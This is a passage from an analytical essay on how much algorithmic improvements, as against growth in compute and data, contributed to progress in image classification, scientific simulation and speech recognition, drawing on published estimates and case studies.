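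The dollar cost of training fell faster. In a public contest, the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy went from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a 184-fold drop. Cheaper cloud computing, better chips and better use of those chips also contributed to the drop, so it is a poor measure of algorithmic progress alone.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how the halving time depends on the target, this time using top-1 accuracy, which counts only the program's single best guess. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy, 7.5 for 70 percent, 6.7 for 80 percent, 5.4 for 84 percent and 0.67 for 88 percent. The tenfold spread comes almost entirely from the last target. At the 88 percent rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 250,000 in a year, which is hard to interpret as a rate of invention. The halving time is probably so short because the older methods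 could hardly reach 88 percent with any amount of compute.

### Estimating the shares by regression

To avoid depending on one target, Erdil and Besiroglu took published results for about a hundred classifiers, with estimates of the compute and the number of images behind each, and fitted a formula to their top-1 accuracy P:

P = S(E) × S(D)

Here S turns any number into one between 0 and 1, E is effective compute and D is effective data. Because the two parts multiply, a classifier with too little data scores badly however much compute it gets. Leaving out a constant, effective compute is

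E = 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute)

The first term represents better algorithms. One year of them helps slightly more than multiplying the compute by 2.7, which raises the logarithm by one. The formula for effective data has the same form, but its yearly term is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so algorithms mainly helped researchers use compute better. In Karpathy's result, the biggest improvements instead came from getting more out of a small dataset. Data was the main limit for the 1989 network, so the kind of algorithm that helps most seems to depend on which input is scarce.

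Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that algorithms doubled effective compute every nine months, or increased it about 2.5-fold a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time is 3.6 to 25 months, equivalent to growth of 10-fold to 1.4-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is well within that interval.

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their estimate is faster than Hernandez and Brown's. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, but their own figure for a slightly easier target, 60 percent, is 7.7 months. The second is that their estimate includes improvements in the software libraries that run neural networks. These libraries mostly make each operation faster without reducing the number of operations, so they should have little effect on compute counted in FLOP. The choice of models may matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks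 found by automated search and used results as first published, while Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with newer code.

Credit for an improvement is hard to divide because the inputs interact. Algorithms may get more or less credit if researchers change them before adding compute and data than if they change them last. Erdil and Besiroglu average the credit over all six possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. In the table, BiT-L is a very large ResNet and ViT-H/14 is a transformer, and both were trained on about 300 million images.

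| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | No change |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | No change |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45 percent of the gain in accuracy to algorithms, 45 percent to compute and 10 percent to data. Shares of a gain in accuracy are not strictly comparable with shares calculated from the logarithms of A and K.

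Algorithms' share of progress was highest in the early years, when researchers were still training on the same 1.2 million images and had smaller budgets. It fell once they scaled up compute and data. The arithmetic reading predicts this pattern. But the regression assumes that algorithms improved at the same rate every year, so the falling share can only reflect growth in the other inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu say they have too little data to tell whether the rate changed.

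One of their findings supports the incentive reading less than it first appears to. Algorithms that save compute explained 11 times as much progress as algorithms that save data between AlexNet and ResNet-50, but only about 7 times as much between AlexNet and one of the latest transformers. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that compute-saving ideas became relatively less important as budgets grew. That is plausible, but because the regression uses fixed yearly rates, it cannot detect researchers turning to other kinds of ideas. It can only show that the same ideas were worth less to people with more compute.

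### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and processes them much as a language model processes words. It can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. The design of a convolutional network assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image. This is mostly true of photographs, so the network has less to learn from examples.

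In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Google researchers trained ResNets and transformers on datasets of different sizes. The ResNets did better after training on 1.3 million images, but the transformers overtook them as the dataset grew to 14 million and then 303 million. A transformer that ran slightly faster than ResNet-50 was much less accurate when both were trained on 9 million images, and more accurate when they were trained on 90 million or more. Someone who compared the two designs only on the smaller datasets would have found the new algorithm worse than the old one.

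The size of the transformers' advantage at large scale is harder to determine. One transformer needed about 680 days of processor-core time to reach 87.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet, while BiT-L had needed 9,900 for 87.5 percent. That is about a 15-fold reduction, but the training runs differed in more than the models' designs. When the researchers trained both kinds of model with matched settings, transformers needed only two to four times less compute for the same performance.

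In this matched comparison, which used all 303 million images, the transformers generally won at small compute budgets too, so the ranking changed mainly with the amount of data. In practice, shortages of data and compute go together, since few teams have hundreds of millions of labeled images, and the 303 million belonged to Google. But they are different problems, and ImageNet results often don't separate their effects. Later work on language models measures more directly how the gain from a better algorithm changes with compute.

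Google DeepMind researchers questioned whether transformers have an advantage even at large scale. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional design from 2021, unchanged apart from simple tuning, on about 4 billion images. It reached 90.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet with 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips, and a small change in the last stage of training raised this to 90.4 percent. They estimated that one leading transformer needed 120,000 core-hours on the same chips to reach 90.2 percent, and another needed 280,000 to reach 90.45 percent. The convolutional network matched the transformers, but it was optimized for TPUs and runs less well on other chips.

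Many papers compare transformers with the original ResNet, which was a weak baseline by the time those papers appeared. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that updated convolutional networks matched or beat transformers of similar size, including after training on a dataset roughly ten times the size of the ImageNet contest's. According to the thesis *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), retraining ResNets with modern procedures also brings their accuracy close to that of transformers. So some of the gain credited to the transformer came from better training methods, which also work on older designs. Measured against a well-trained convolutional network, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at large scale may be close to 1.

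The need for huge datasets threatened to shut out laboratories without large computing facilities. Soon after the 2020 paper, another team responded with DeiT, a transformer that learns partly by imitating the answers of a convolutional network. The thesis fits this case, because a shortage led to a new method, and the method worked by transferring the older design's strengths.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked at how the two designs perform in specialist fields. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares two versions of a program that finds objects in aerial and satellite images, one with a convolutional network of 95 million parameters and one with a transformer of 97 million. On one standard dataset, the convolutional version scored 11 points higher on a common measure of accuracy, although the transformer trained about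 15 percent faster. In *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025), where programs predict how easily fluid passes through a material, convolutional networks learned faster, and transformers became more accurate only with much longer training.

*nnFoundation* (2026) compared both kinds of network with more data, training them on 630,000 three-dimensional medical scans and then trying larger versions. The larger transformer was substantially better than the smaller one. The larger convolutional network beat the smaller one only on two detection tasks, where results were noisy, and took much more computing power to adapt to new tasks. The team kept a small convolutional network and a large transformer because each was better at different tasks. These results agree more with the Google paper of 2020 than with the tie that Smith and colleagues found, but they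 concern one field and one way of training, and a different convolutional design might have gained more from its extra size.

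## Simulation and other scientific computing

Since the 1940s, physicists and engineers have simulated nuclear reactions, air flow and the climate on the biggest computers of their day. By several accounts, algorithms have contributed as much to this work as the machines, or more. They should have contributed little if algorithms matter most where computing power is scarce, so scientific computing is the strongest counterexample to that hypothesis.

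The winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for the fastest scientific programs, show roughly how much these fields scaled up. The 1988 winner ran on eight processors at 1 billion operations a second, and the 2006 winner ran on 131,072 processors at 207 trillion (Keyes, 2007, *Petaflop/s, seriously*). Speed increased 207,000-fold in 18 years, when Moore's law alone would have given a factor of about 500.

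### The Poisson equation on a grid

The Poisson equation relates a quantity spread through space, such as electric potential, to its sources, such as charges. To solve it on a computer, a researcher fills a cube with a grid of n points in each direction. The value at each point must equal the average of its six neighbors plus a contribution from any source there. With n = 64, there are 262,144 unknown values and one equation for each.

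*Banded elimination* solves the equations exactly by using each one to remove an unknown from the others. If we number the points layer by layer, a point's neighbor in the next layer is n² places further along, so each equation involves only unknowns within n² places of its own. Removing one unknown changes about n² numbers in each of about n² later equations. There are n³ unknowns, so the method takes about n³ × n² × n² = n⁷ operations.

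*Multigrid* starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts each value to fit its neighbors. This quickly removes errors that vary from one point to the next, but it is very slow to remove errors that stretch across the whole cube, because information travels only a short way in each round. On a grid with half as many points in each direction, a broad error covers fewer points, so adjustment works faster. Multigrid moves the remaining error to coarser and coarser grids, reduces it there, and carries the corrections back. Each grid has an eighth as many points as the one before, so the work in a round trip is proportional to n³ × (1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + ...), or about 1.14 n³. The number of round trips does not need to grow with n, so the total work is also proportional to n³.

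Two other methods came between these. The table uses the costs and dates in Keyes's slides, omits constant factors, and uses base-2 logarithms.

| Year | Method | Operations | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Banded elimination | n⁷ | 4.4 × 10¹² | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1950 | Successive over-relaxation, which overshoots each adjustment | n⁴ log n | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁹ |
| 1971 | Conjugate gradients, which bases each correction on earlier ones | n³·⁵ log n | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁸ |
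| 1984 | Full multigrid | n³ | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁶ |

Moving from elimination to multigrid cuts the work from n⁷ to n³, a gain of n⁴. At n = 64, the gain is about 16.8 million, or 24 doublings. Keyes notes that Moore's law, at one doubling every 18 months, would take about 36 years to match this, almost exactly the time between the two methods. Algorithms therefore account for 50 percent of the combined gain, counted in doublings, or 57 percent if computing power doubles every two years.

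If a faster machine lets the researcher use n = 128, the grid has eight times as many points, so multigrid needs eight times as much computation. Its gain over elimination rises to 128⁴, or about 268 million, which is 28 doublings. An eightfold increase in compute has therefore made the gain 16 times as large. If C is the amount of computation elimination needs, the gain is C^(4/7), so it is scale-dependent.

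On a very small machine, the same algorithm would hardly have been worth inventing. An early computer at the University of Pisa had room for about 4,000 numbers. Elimination stores about n⁵ numbers, so it would have run out of memory beyond n = 5. On that grid of 125 points, the gain is at most a factor of 625, and the omitted constant factors could easily cancel much of that.

The factor of 16.8 million compares operation counts, not measured running times. In *The co-evolution of computational physics and high-performance computing*, Dongarra and Keyes (2024) note that methods such as conjugate gradients typically reach about 1 percent of a computer's peak speed, because the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. Elimination can get much closer to the peak. If multigrid is as slow as conjugate gradients, its gain in running time at n = 64 could be up to 100 times smaller, but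 would still be more than 100,000-fold.

The choice of reference algorithm matters more for the share of progress due to algorithms. Successive over-relaxation replaced elimination after three years and accounts for about 15 of the 24 doublings from algorithms. From 1950 to 1984, algorithms gained a factor of 384, or about 8.6 doublings, while hardware at Keyes's rate gained almost 23. Starting in 1950 lowers the algorithmic share from 50 to 27 percent.

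### Why bigger machines need better algorithms

Dongarra and Keyes observe that better hardware usually changes the constant factors in a calculation's running time, while better algorithms can change the exponents. They list at least one such algorithmic advance for every decade since the 1960s. The table shows how much four of them help at different problem sizes N, again ignoring constant factors.

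| Method | Cost before and after | N = 1,000 | N = 1 million | N = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Fourier transform (1960s), which splits a signal into frequencies | N² → N log N | 100 | 50,000 | 33 million |
| Multigrid (1970s) | N^(4/3) log N → N | 100 | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Fast multipole (1980s), which treats distant groups of particles as one | N² → N | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
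| Multilevel Monte Carlo (2000s), which does most of its random sampling on coarse grids | N^(3/2) → N (log N)² | 0.3 | 2.5 | 35 |

Every gain grows with the size of the problem. On the smallest problem, the last method would be slower than the one before it, so someone with a small computer might reasonably have rejected it.

Researchers with a larger computer usually simulate something larger or more detailed, because otherwise the parts of the program that cannot run in parallel would take up most of the time. The memory they need grows with the size of the simulation, N. If the number of operations grows faster than N, each run takes longer on the larger computer, even if the program uses every processor perfectly.

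Keyes gives the example of simulating heat spreading through a flat plate. A simple simulation calculates each moment directly from the last, and it becomes unstable unless the time step shrinks with the square of the grid spacing. If a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 points takes one day, a grid of 10,000 × 10,000 takes three months on a machine 100 times as large, and one of 100,000 × 100,000 takes 27 years on a machine 10,000 times as large. *Implicit* methods solve a set of equations at each step, which keeps the simulation stable with much longer steps. If an implicit step takes 1,000 times as much computation but the simulation needs only a millionth as many steps, the total computation falls 1,000-fold.

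A program's bottleneck can also move as machines grow. Keyes considers a simulation where the work of calculating the physics grows in proportion to the problem size N and the work of solving the equations grows as N^(3/2). If the solver takes half the running time on 64 processors, it takes 97 percent on about 65,000. An infinitely fast solver would make the program twice as fast on the small machine and 33 times as fast on the large one.

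According to the U.S. Department of Energy's 2004 report *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, most methods for calculating how electrons behave in a material require computation that grows at least as the cube of the number of atoms. A thousandfold increase in computing power therefore allows at most ten times as many atoms, whereas a method whose computation grew in proportion to the number of atoms would allow a thousand times as many.

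### Evidence from supercomputing

The next table lists the best-known estimates for simulation and related fields. Spin models are grids of tiny magnets that physicists use to study how materials become magnetic. In an N-body simulation, every particle attracts or repels every other, as stars in a galaxy do. The figures for N-body simulation and sparse linear systems (sets of equations whose coefficients are mostly zero) come from quotations in Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias. The figures for spin models come from the Department of Energy's report, which credits the physicist David Landau with the underlying observation.

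| Problem | Period | Algorithms | Hardware | Algorithmic share | Share if compute doubled yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson equation, n = 64 | About 36 years | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 50% | 40% |
| Sparse linear systems | 25 years | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 60% | 44% |
| Spin models | 1970–1995 | 10⁷ | 10³ | 70% | 48% |
| N-body simulation | 30 years | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 59% | 53% |

The last column allows for bigger budgets as well as faster chips. The speed of the Gordon Bell winners roughly doubled every year, and the column assumes that researchers in each field increased their compute at that rate throughout. This probably overstates the growth in compute, especially before the 1980s, so the column probably underestimates the algorithmic share, which is still between 40 and 53 percent. The gains from algorithms are roughly 60 to 115 percent a year, compared with 22 percent for mixed integer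 programming between 2001 and 2020.

None of these figures is a careful measurement like the time-leap experiment or Koch and colleagues' tests. The Poisson figure is a calculation that anyone can check, but it describes an idealized problem. The figures for spin models are one expert's round numbers. The quotations on Overcoming Bias include no details of the programs or machines. The fast multipole method alone would produce the N-body gain of 10¹⁰ only in a simulation with about 10 billion particles, so the figure either describes the very largest simulations or includes other improvements, such as longer time steps.

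The evidence from magnetohydrodynamics, the study of electrically conducting fluids such as the hot gas in a fusion reactor, is weaker still. It is a chart of the "effective speed" of fusion simulations over about 30 years, in which hardware and algorithms seem to contribute about equally. *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report* (Jardin, 2003) published the chart after a workshop where about 250 scientists made the case for large-scale simulation, and the Department of Energy's report reused it. Grace found that the chart came with little explanation and that its lines seemed to refer to somewhat different applications. A blog post from the Computing Community Consortium, an American group that promotes computing research, describes an MIT researcher using the fusion and electric potential comparisons to argue that algorithms rival hardware. Several apparently independent sources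 for this claim therefore rely on the same one or two charts.

Individual improvements to working programs tend to be more modest. NERSC, an American supercomputing center, reports in *Improved Algorithm Speeds Up Fusion Code by a Factor of 5* that a better algorithm made the fusion program NIMROD five times faster. NIMROD solves several large sets of equations at every time step, so its solver is the natural place to look for speedups.

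### Lattice quantum chromodynamics

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of quarks and gluons, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. In lattice QCD, physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, then repeat the calculation on finer grids to estimate the continuous result. The compute required grows roughly as the seventh power of the grid's fineness, so halving the gap between points takes about 128 times as much compute. A machine a thousand times faster can shrink the gap by a factor of only about 2.7.

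Under these conditions, better mathematics can help more than a faster machine. Physicists found ways to write the theory on a grid that give smaller errors at the same spacing. A formulation that is as accurate at twice the spacing needs up to 128 times less computing, before counting the extra work at each point. The Department of Energy's report concluded that the gains from these advances in the preceding several years had "far outweighed those from increases in computing power".

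The new formulations also needed more computing power than the old ones. American lattice QCD researchers had just under 1 trillion operations a second between them in 2004, and the report projected that they would need several thousand times as much to use the most promising formulations with realistic quark masses. They already knew about better algorithms that they lacked the computing power to run, which is one of the explanations Hanson proposed for why progress in algorithms follows progress in hardware. The report was a request for money for both bigger machines and better algorithms, which was a reason to stress that each needed the other. But other physicists could easily check how much computing power the new formulations needed.

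The same researchers also worked hard to get more compute, instead of treating better algorithms as a replacement for it. According to Dongarra and Keyes, physicists at Columbia University helped build a computer specially for QCD in 2004. IBM then recruited four particle physicists to work on its design, and the resulting Blue Gene supercomputers topped the world ranking for four years in a row.

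But greater computing power does not always bring better algorithms. Between 70 and 90 percent of the compute in lattice QCD went to solving large sets of equations, and as of 2004 nobody had sped this up with standard multigrid methods, because the coefficients vary almost at random from point to point. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory note that for some applications, no multigrid method exists whose computation grows in proportion to N. Other multigrid methods lose efficiency on parallel machines, because some of the best ways of adjusting the values have to handle the points one after another. The loss is greater on machines with more processors but little memory on each.

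### Weather forecasting

Weather services also run simulations on supercomputers, but it is hard to divide their progress between algorithms and computing power because more observations or a better understanding of clouds improve forecasts too. The 2022 case studies, which include weather prediction, are consistent with algorithms having contributed almost as much as computing power.

Machine-learned forecasts shift most of the computation from running a program to training it. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, released in 2023, trained for about four weeks on 32 chips and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. The training took as much chip time as about 1.3 million forecasts. The algorithmic gain looks enormous if training is left out, but otherwise depends on how many forecasts people run. GraphCast also learned from records that meteorologists had made by running a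 conventional weather model on decades of old observations, so some of its apparent algorithmic gain comes from earlier computation, as with Stockfish's neural network.

### How common are large gains?

The examples so far are famous partly because the gains were large. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, took a much broader sample. They identified 113 algorithm families from textbooks in 11 areas of computer science, aiming for one textbook per area per decade since the 1960s. A family is a group of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. On average, a family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

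They counted an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case cost grows with the size of the problem. They measured hardware progress by the growth in a standard measure of processor speed between 1978 and 2017. The table gives their results for the 110 families where they could calculate a rate.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
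|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

For the median algorithm family, gains from better algorithms would overtake gains from hardware at a problem size of about 1 trillion. Every row covers the same algorithms, so the differences between rows come entirely from problem size. In nearest-neighbor search, for example, better algorithms improve performance by a factor of 15 with 100 points and about 4 million with 100 million points.

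Just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement even on large problems, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, mostly because someone replaced an algorithm whose number of operations grew exponentially with problem size. Asymptotic improvements, which slow this growth, become more valuable as problems get larger, but many fields have none.

Sherry and Thompson's method ignores constant factors, which could mislead if better algorithms tend to have higher overheads. When they counted the steps more exactly for 65 percent of the families, the results were nearly the same. Matrix multiplication is an exception. As far as they know, nobody has ever implemented a 1990 algorithm with lower asymptotic complexity, or its successors, because the overheads are so large that even the largest computers are too small for these algorithms to be worthwhile.

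Their definition also leaves out a lot of useful progress. Clause learning made SAT solvers far faster in practice, but it would not count because the worst case still takes exponential time. They also excluded approximate methods, which presumably include multigrid and most of the other methods that simulations use. Weather prediction and chess ratings were unsuitable because they have no mathematically defined problem or no provably best answer. The share of families that barely improved therefore probably makes progress in practice look smaller than it was.

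The timing of the improvements is a problem for Hanson's theory. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families already known. The rate fell in later decades, although computers kept getting faster and problems kept getting larger. One likely reason is that researchers ran out of possible improvements, since later work found that around half of the problems already have asymptotically optimal algorithms. Researchers may also have turned to approximate methods.

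### The follow-up on approximation

The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of stops. Finding the exact answer for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examines how common such gains are across 118 problems. About 40 percent have an approximate algorithm, and for about 20 percent approximation substantially lowers the asymptotic complexity. With approximation, the share of problems whose complexity grows no faster than the size of the input rises from 35 to 43 percent. Approximation therefore helps most with very large datasets, where slower algorithms are impractical.

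But 85 to 90 percent of the problems had no noticeable speedup over the best exact algorithm, whether the size was a thousand, a million or a billion. Increasing the size or the permitted error changed the category of only about 10 percent of them. Sherry and Thompson found that problem size mattered more, probably because they studied a different kind of gain. The gains in the 2026 study tend to be either negligible or enormous, and replacing an exponential-time algorithm with a faster one is already an enormous gain at a size of a thousand.

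Simulation may be unusually well suited to approximation. A grid only approximates a physical system, so there is no point in solving its equations far more precisely than the grid justifies. Li and colleagues found that 75 percent of the problems with approximate algorithms have one that can get arbitrarily close to the right answer given more computation. These include many of the numerical problems in science. The average across all of computer science may therefore be a poor guide to fields that rely heavily on supercomputers.

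### Larger machines and the three readings

On the arithmetic reading, algorithms should have a small share of progress in fields where compute grows quickly, but this follows from the formula only if the algorithmic gain A stays the same. In scientific computing, A seems to have grown along with K, so algorithms' share stayed around one half even on generous assumptions about compute growth.

The idea that scarcity gives people more incentive to improve algorithms fits the evidence less well, since people with the world's largest computers kept looking for ways to use less computation. Acemoglu's market-size effect could explain this, because a saving is worth more to someone who does more computing.

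The incentive reading could still hold if scarcity means wanting more compute than one has, because these researchers were short of compute in that sense. In the 1950s, the physicist Enrico Fermi predicted that demand for calculations would soon be "beyond the capacity of just one machine", and the Department of Energy's report describes nanoscience as able to use all the compute it can get. By this definition, supercomputer users may be shorter of compute than anyone, while SAT researchers, who gain little from extra processors, are hardly short of it. This version of the hypothesis may well be true, but it no longer predicts that algorithms contribute most where budgets are small.

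Algorithms that lower asymptotic complexity contribute more where computing power is plentiful rather than scarce, because their advantage grows with the size of the problem. Some gains in language models also grow with compute, but researchers have to find these by experiment because no formula predicts them.

Even so, more compute does not always raise the return to new research. A program that solves the Poisson equation must output n³ values, so its number of operations can't grow more slowly than n³. Multigrid already achieves that, so later improvements can only reduce the constant factor. Going from n = 64 to n = 1,024 still raises multigrid's advantage over elimination from a factor of 16.8 million to 1.1 trillion, another 16 doublings, with no new algorithm. An algorithmic gain measured against a 1947 method would therefore keep growing with computing power, even if research on algorithms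 had stopped in 1984.

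## Speech recognition

Speech researchers worked for decades on much smaller machines than the physicists and engineers who ran large simulations. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) recall that the fastest computer available for routine speech research in 1976 was a PDP-10 with 4 megabytes of memory. They estimate that systems in 2014 had a million times more computing power for training. This growth equals a doubling every 1.9 years, almost exactly the rate of Moore's law, so speech recognition fits the definition of a compute-scarce field over this period.

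Huang and colleagues also write that the basic learning and decoding algorithms changed little in those 40 years, although researchers made many smaller improvements. They don't estimate how much those improvements contributed. To account for half of the progress, algorithms would have had to contribute another factor of a million.

Researchers usually score speech recognition by *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Rates from different decades are hard to compare because researchers moved to harder speech whenever they did well on easier speech.

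### Harpy and beam search

In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), began a five-year program to build machines that understand connected speech. The targets included a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, a narrow task with an artificial grammar, and a rate of less than 10 percent for semantic errors, which are misunderstandings that would lead to the wrong response. Programs could use about 300 million instructions per second of speech, according to Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Reddy led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, where his team built several systems in turn and expected to throw most of them away.

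Hearsay-I (1972) followed the most promising interpretation first. Over a wide range of tasks, it got 69 percent of sentences wrong and used 3 to 15 million instructions per second of speech. Dragon (1974) put every sentence that the grammar allowed into one network and searched all the paths through it in parallel. It got 51 percent of sentences wrong but needed 14 to 50 million instructions per second of speech, and its computation grew in proportion to the size of the network.

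Harpy (1976) kept the network but searched only part of it, using a method called *beam search*:

1. Compare the first segment of the recording with the sounds that can begin a sentence, and score each match.
2. Extend every surviving path by one segment and update its score.
3. Find the best score and drop all paths that fall too far below it.
4. Repeat until the recording ends, then choose the best complete path.

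If a network has 10,000 states and 200 survive each step, beam search does about a fiftieth of the work of a full search. But the program can permanently drop the right sentence if it scores poorly early on. A wider beam makes this less likely but takes more computation.

On a document-retrieval task with 1,011 words, Harpy got 3 percent of words wrong and made 5 percent semantic errors. Its PDP-10 executed 0.35 million instructions a second, so Harpy ran 80 times slower than real time, according to KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program*. A three-second sentence took four minutes and cost about five dollars to process. But Harpy used 28 million instructions per second of speech, about a tenth of the target. Hearsay-II, the team's other system of 1976, made 16 percent semantic errors with the same grammar and was 2 to 20 times slower, though its designers also wanted it to handle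 less restricted language.

Harpy is the strongest evidence for the scarcity hypothesis in speech recognition. A team with a slow computer and a deadline found a way to use much less computation, and beam search remained the most widely used search technique for decades. But the tenfold reduction is relative to a committee's estimate, not the measured computation used by an older program, so it is not a compute-equivalent gain. The test was also easy, with five cooperative speakers, a close microphone and 20 to 30 sentences from each speaker for tuning.

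### Hidden Markov models

Dragon was an early example of the statistical approach that came to dominate the field, which used hidden Markov models. A *hidden Markov model* treats speech as the output of a process that moves through a sequence of unobserved states, such as the start of an "s" or the middle of a vowel. The model has one set of probabilities for moving between states and another for the kinds of sound each state produces.

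Take the word "see", with one state for the "s" and one for the vowel, and a recording of three short frames: a hiss, a hum and another hum. Suppose the process stays in its current state with probability 0.6 and moves on with probability 0.4. The "s" state produces a hiss 80 percent of the time and a hum 20 percent, and the vowel state produces a hum 90 percent of the time. The process can get from the "s" to the vowel in two ways:

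- Staying in the "s" for two frames has probability 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.035.
- Moving on after one frame has probability 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.156.

The second path is 4.5 times as likely, so the vowel probably began in the second frame. A recognizer repeats this calculation for other words, multiplies each result by how likely the word is in its context, and picks the word with the highest score.

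The forward-backward algorithm estimates the probabilities, so researchers do not need to set them by hand. It starts with rough values, calculates how likely each frame is to have come from each state, updates the probabilities accordingly, and repeats. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM used this approach to develop speech recognition in the 1970s, without ARPA funding. Robert Mercer, a member of the group, said in 1985 that "there is no data like more data".

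*The Harpy speech recognition system*, the thesis by Harpy's designer Bruce Lowerre, explains that Harpy dropped Dragon's transition probabilities. The system that best suited a 1976 computer therefore left out part of the approach that the field used for the next 30 years. Sphinx, demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in 1987, restored the probabilities. It was the first system to recognize continuous speech from a large vocabulary accurately for any speaker, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to training on recordings of many people.

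### Slow gains on desktop computers

From the late 1980s, researchers compared systems in annual evaluations. Early tests used sentences read aloud, with vocabularies of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 words, and later ones used news broadcasts and telephone conversations. By 1996 laboratory systems got between 5 and 10 percent of words wrong on continuous speech from any speaker. Conversation was much harder, and around 2011 a strong system of the standard type still got 27.4 percent of words wrong on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls.

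Vocabulary size is a poor measure of difficulty. The IBM group preferred *perplexity*, roughly the number of words that could plausibly come next. Harpy's artificial grammar kept this number small, so its 3 percent error rate does not mean it was better than systems built 35 years later.

Scarce computing power shaped priorities in commercial work. Dragon Systems, led by Dragon's designer James Baker, spent 15 years developing the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, aiming for the best speech recognition that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. Huang and colleagues, who include Baker, attribute its success to simplified algorithms with a better trade-off between cost and performance, rather than to new algorithms with lower error rates. The incentive reading predicts this. The simplified algorithms brought existing accuracy to cheaper machines, but probably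 did less to raise the best achievable accuracy.

Researchers were short of computing power at any given time, but they could expect faster computers, which also weakened their incentive to improve algorithms. Huang and colleagues write that designers of speech systems mostly ignored parallel algorithms, partly because hardware had improved so reliably.

### Neural networks that waited for faster machines

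From the 1980s to about 2010, most systems described the sounds of each state in a hidden Markov model with a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of bell curves. Around 1990, several researchers replaced the bell curves with a neural network and kept the rest of the model. Bourlard and Morgan report in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition* that fairly simple networks could do this.

A neural acoustic model reads a window of frames and outputs the probability of each state in a hidden Markov model. The hidden Markov model uses the probability of the sound given the state, so the program divides each output by how common the state is. If the network gives 30 percent to a state that makes up a tenth of speech and 20 percent to one that makes up a hundredth, the scores are 3 and 20, so the rarer state fits the sound better.

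*Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes a hybrid system with a vocabulary of 65,532 words. Its largest network had a single layer of 8,000 units between input and output, and about 2.5 million parameters. Training it on 142 hours of speech took 21 days on special-purpose hardware. This network had a word error rate of 25.4 percent, compared with 27.2 percent for the best network half its size, though better training labels also contributed to the improvement.

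Robinson and colleagues had earlier trained 16 combinations of network size and dataset size, and accuracy kept improving as both grew. Ellis and Morgan (1999), in *Size matters*, found the same on news broadcasts, with diminishing returns for the largest systems. Researchers therefore had evidence that bigger networks would help, about a decade before most of them could train such networks.

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint article by four research groups, explains why the early networks did not displace Gaussian mixtures. Neither the hardware nor the learning methods were good enough to train networks with many layers on large datasets, and networks with one layer were not much better than Gaussian mixtures. People mostly used the networks to supply extra inputs to the older systems.

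### The deep networks of 2009 to 2012

The new networks had several layers between input and output. They first succeeded in 2009 on TIMIT, a dataset small enough for researchers to try many variations, and then on much larger tasks. The table gives error rates that Hinton and colleagues collected. These are word error rates, except for Bing, where they are the percentage of sentences with an error.

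| Task | Hours of training speech | Deep network | Gaussian mixture, same data | Gaussian mixture, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard, second test | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
| English news broadcasts | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3% | | 16.0% (far more hours) |
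| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | |

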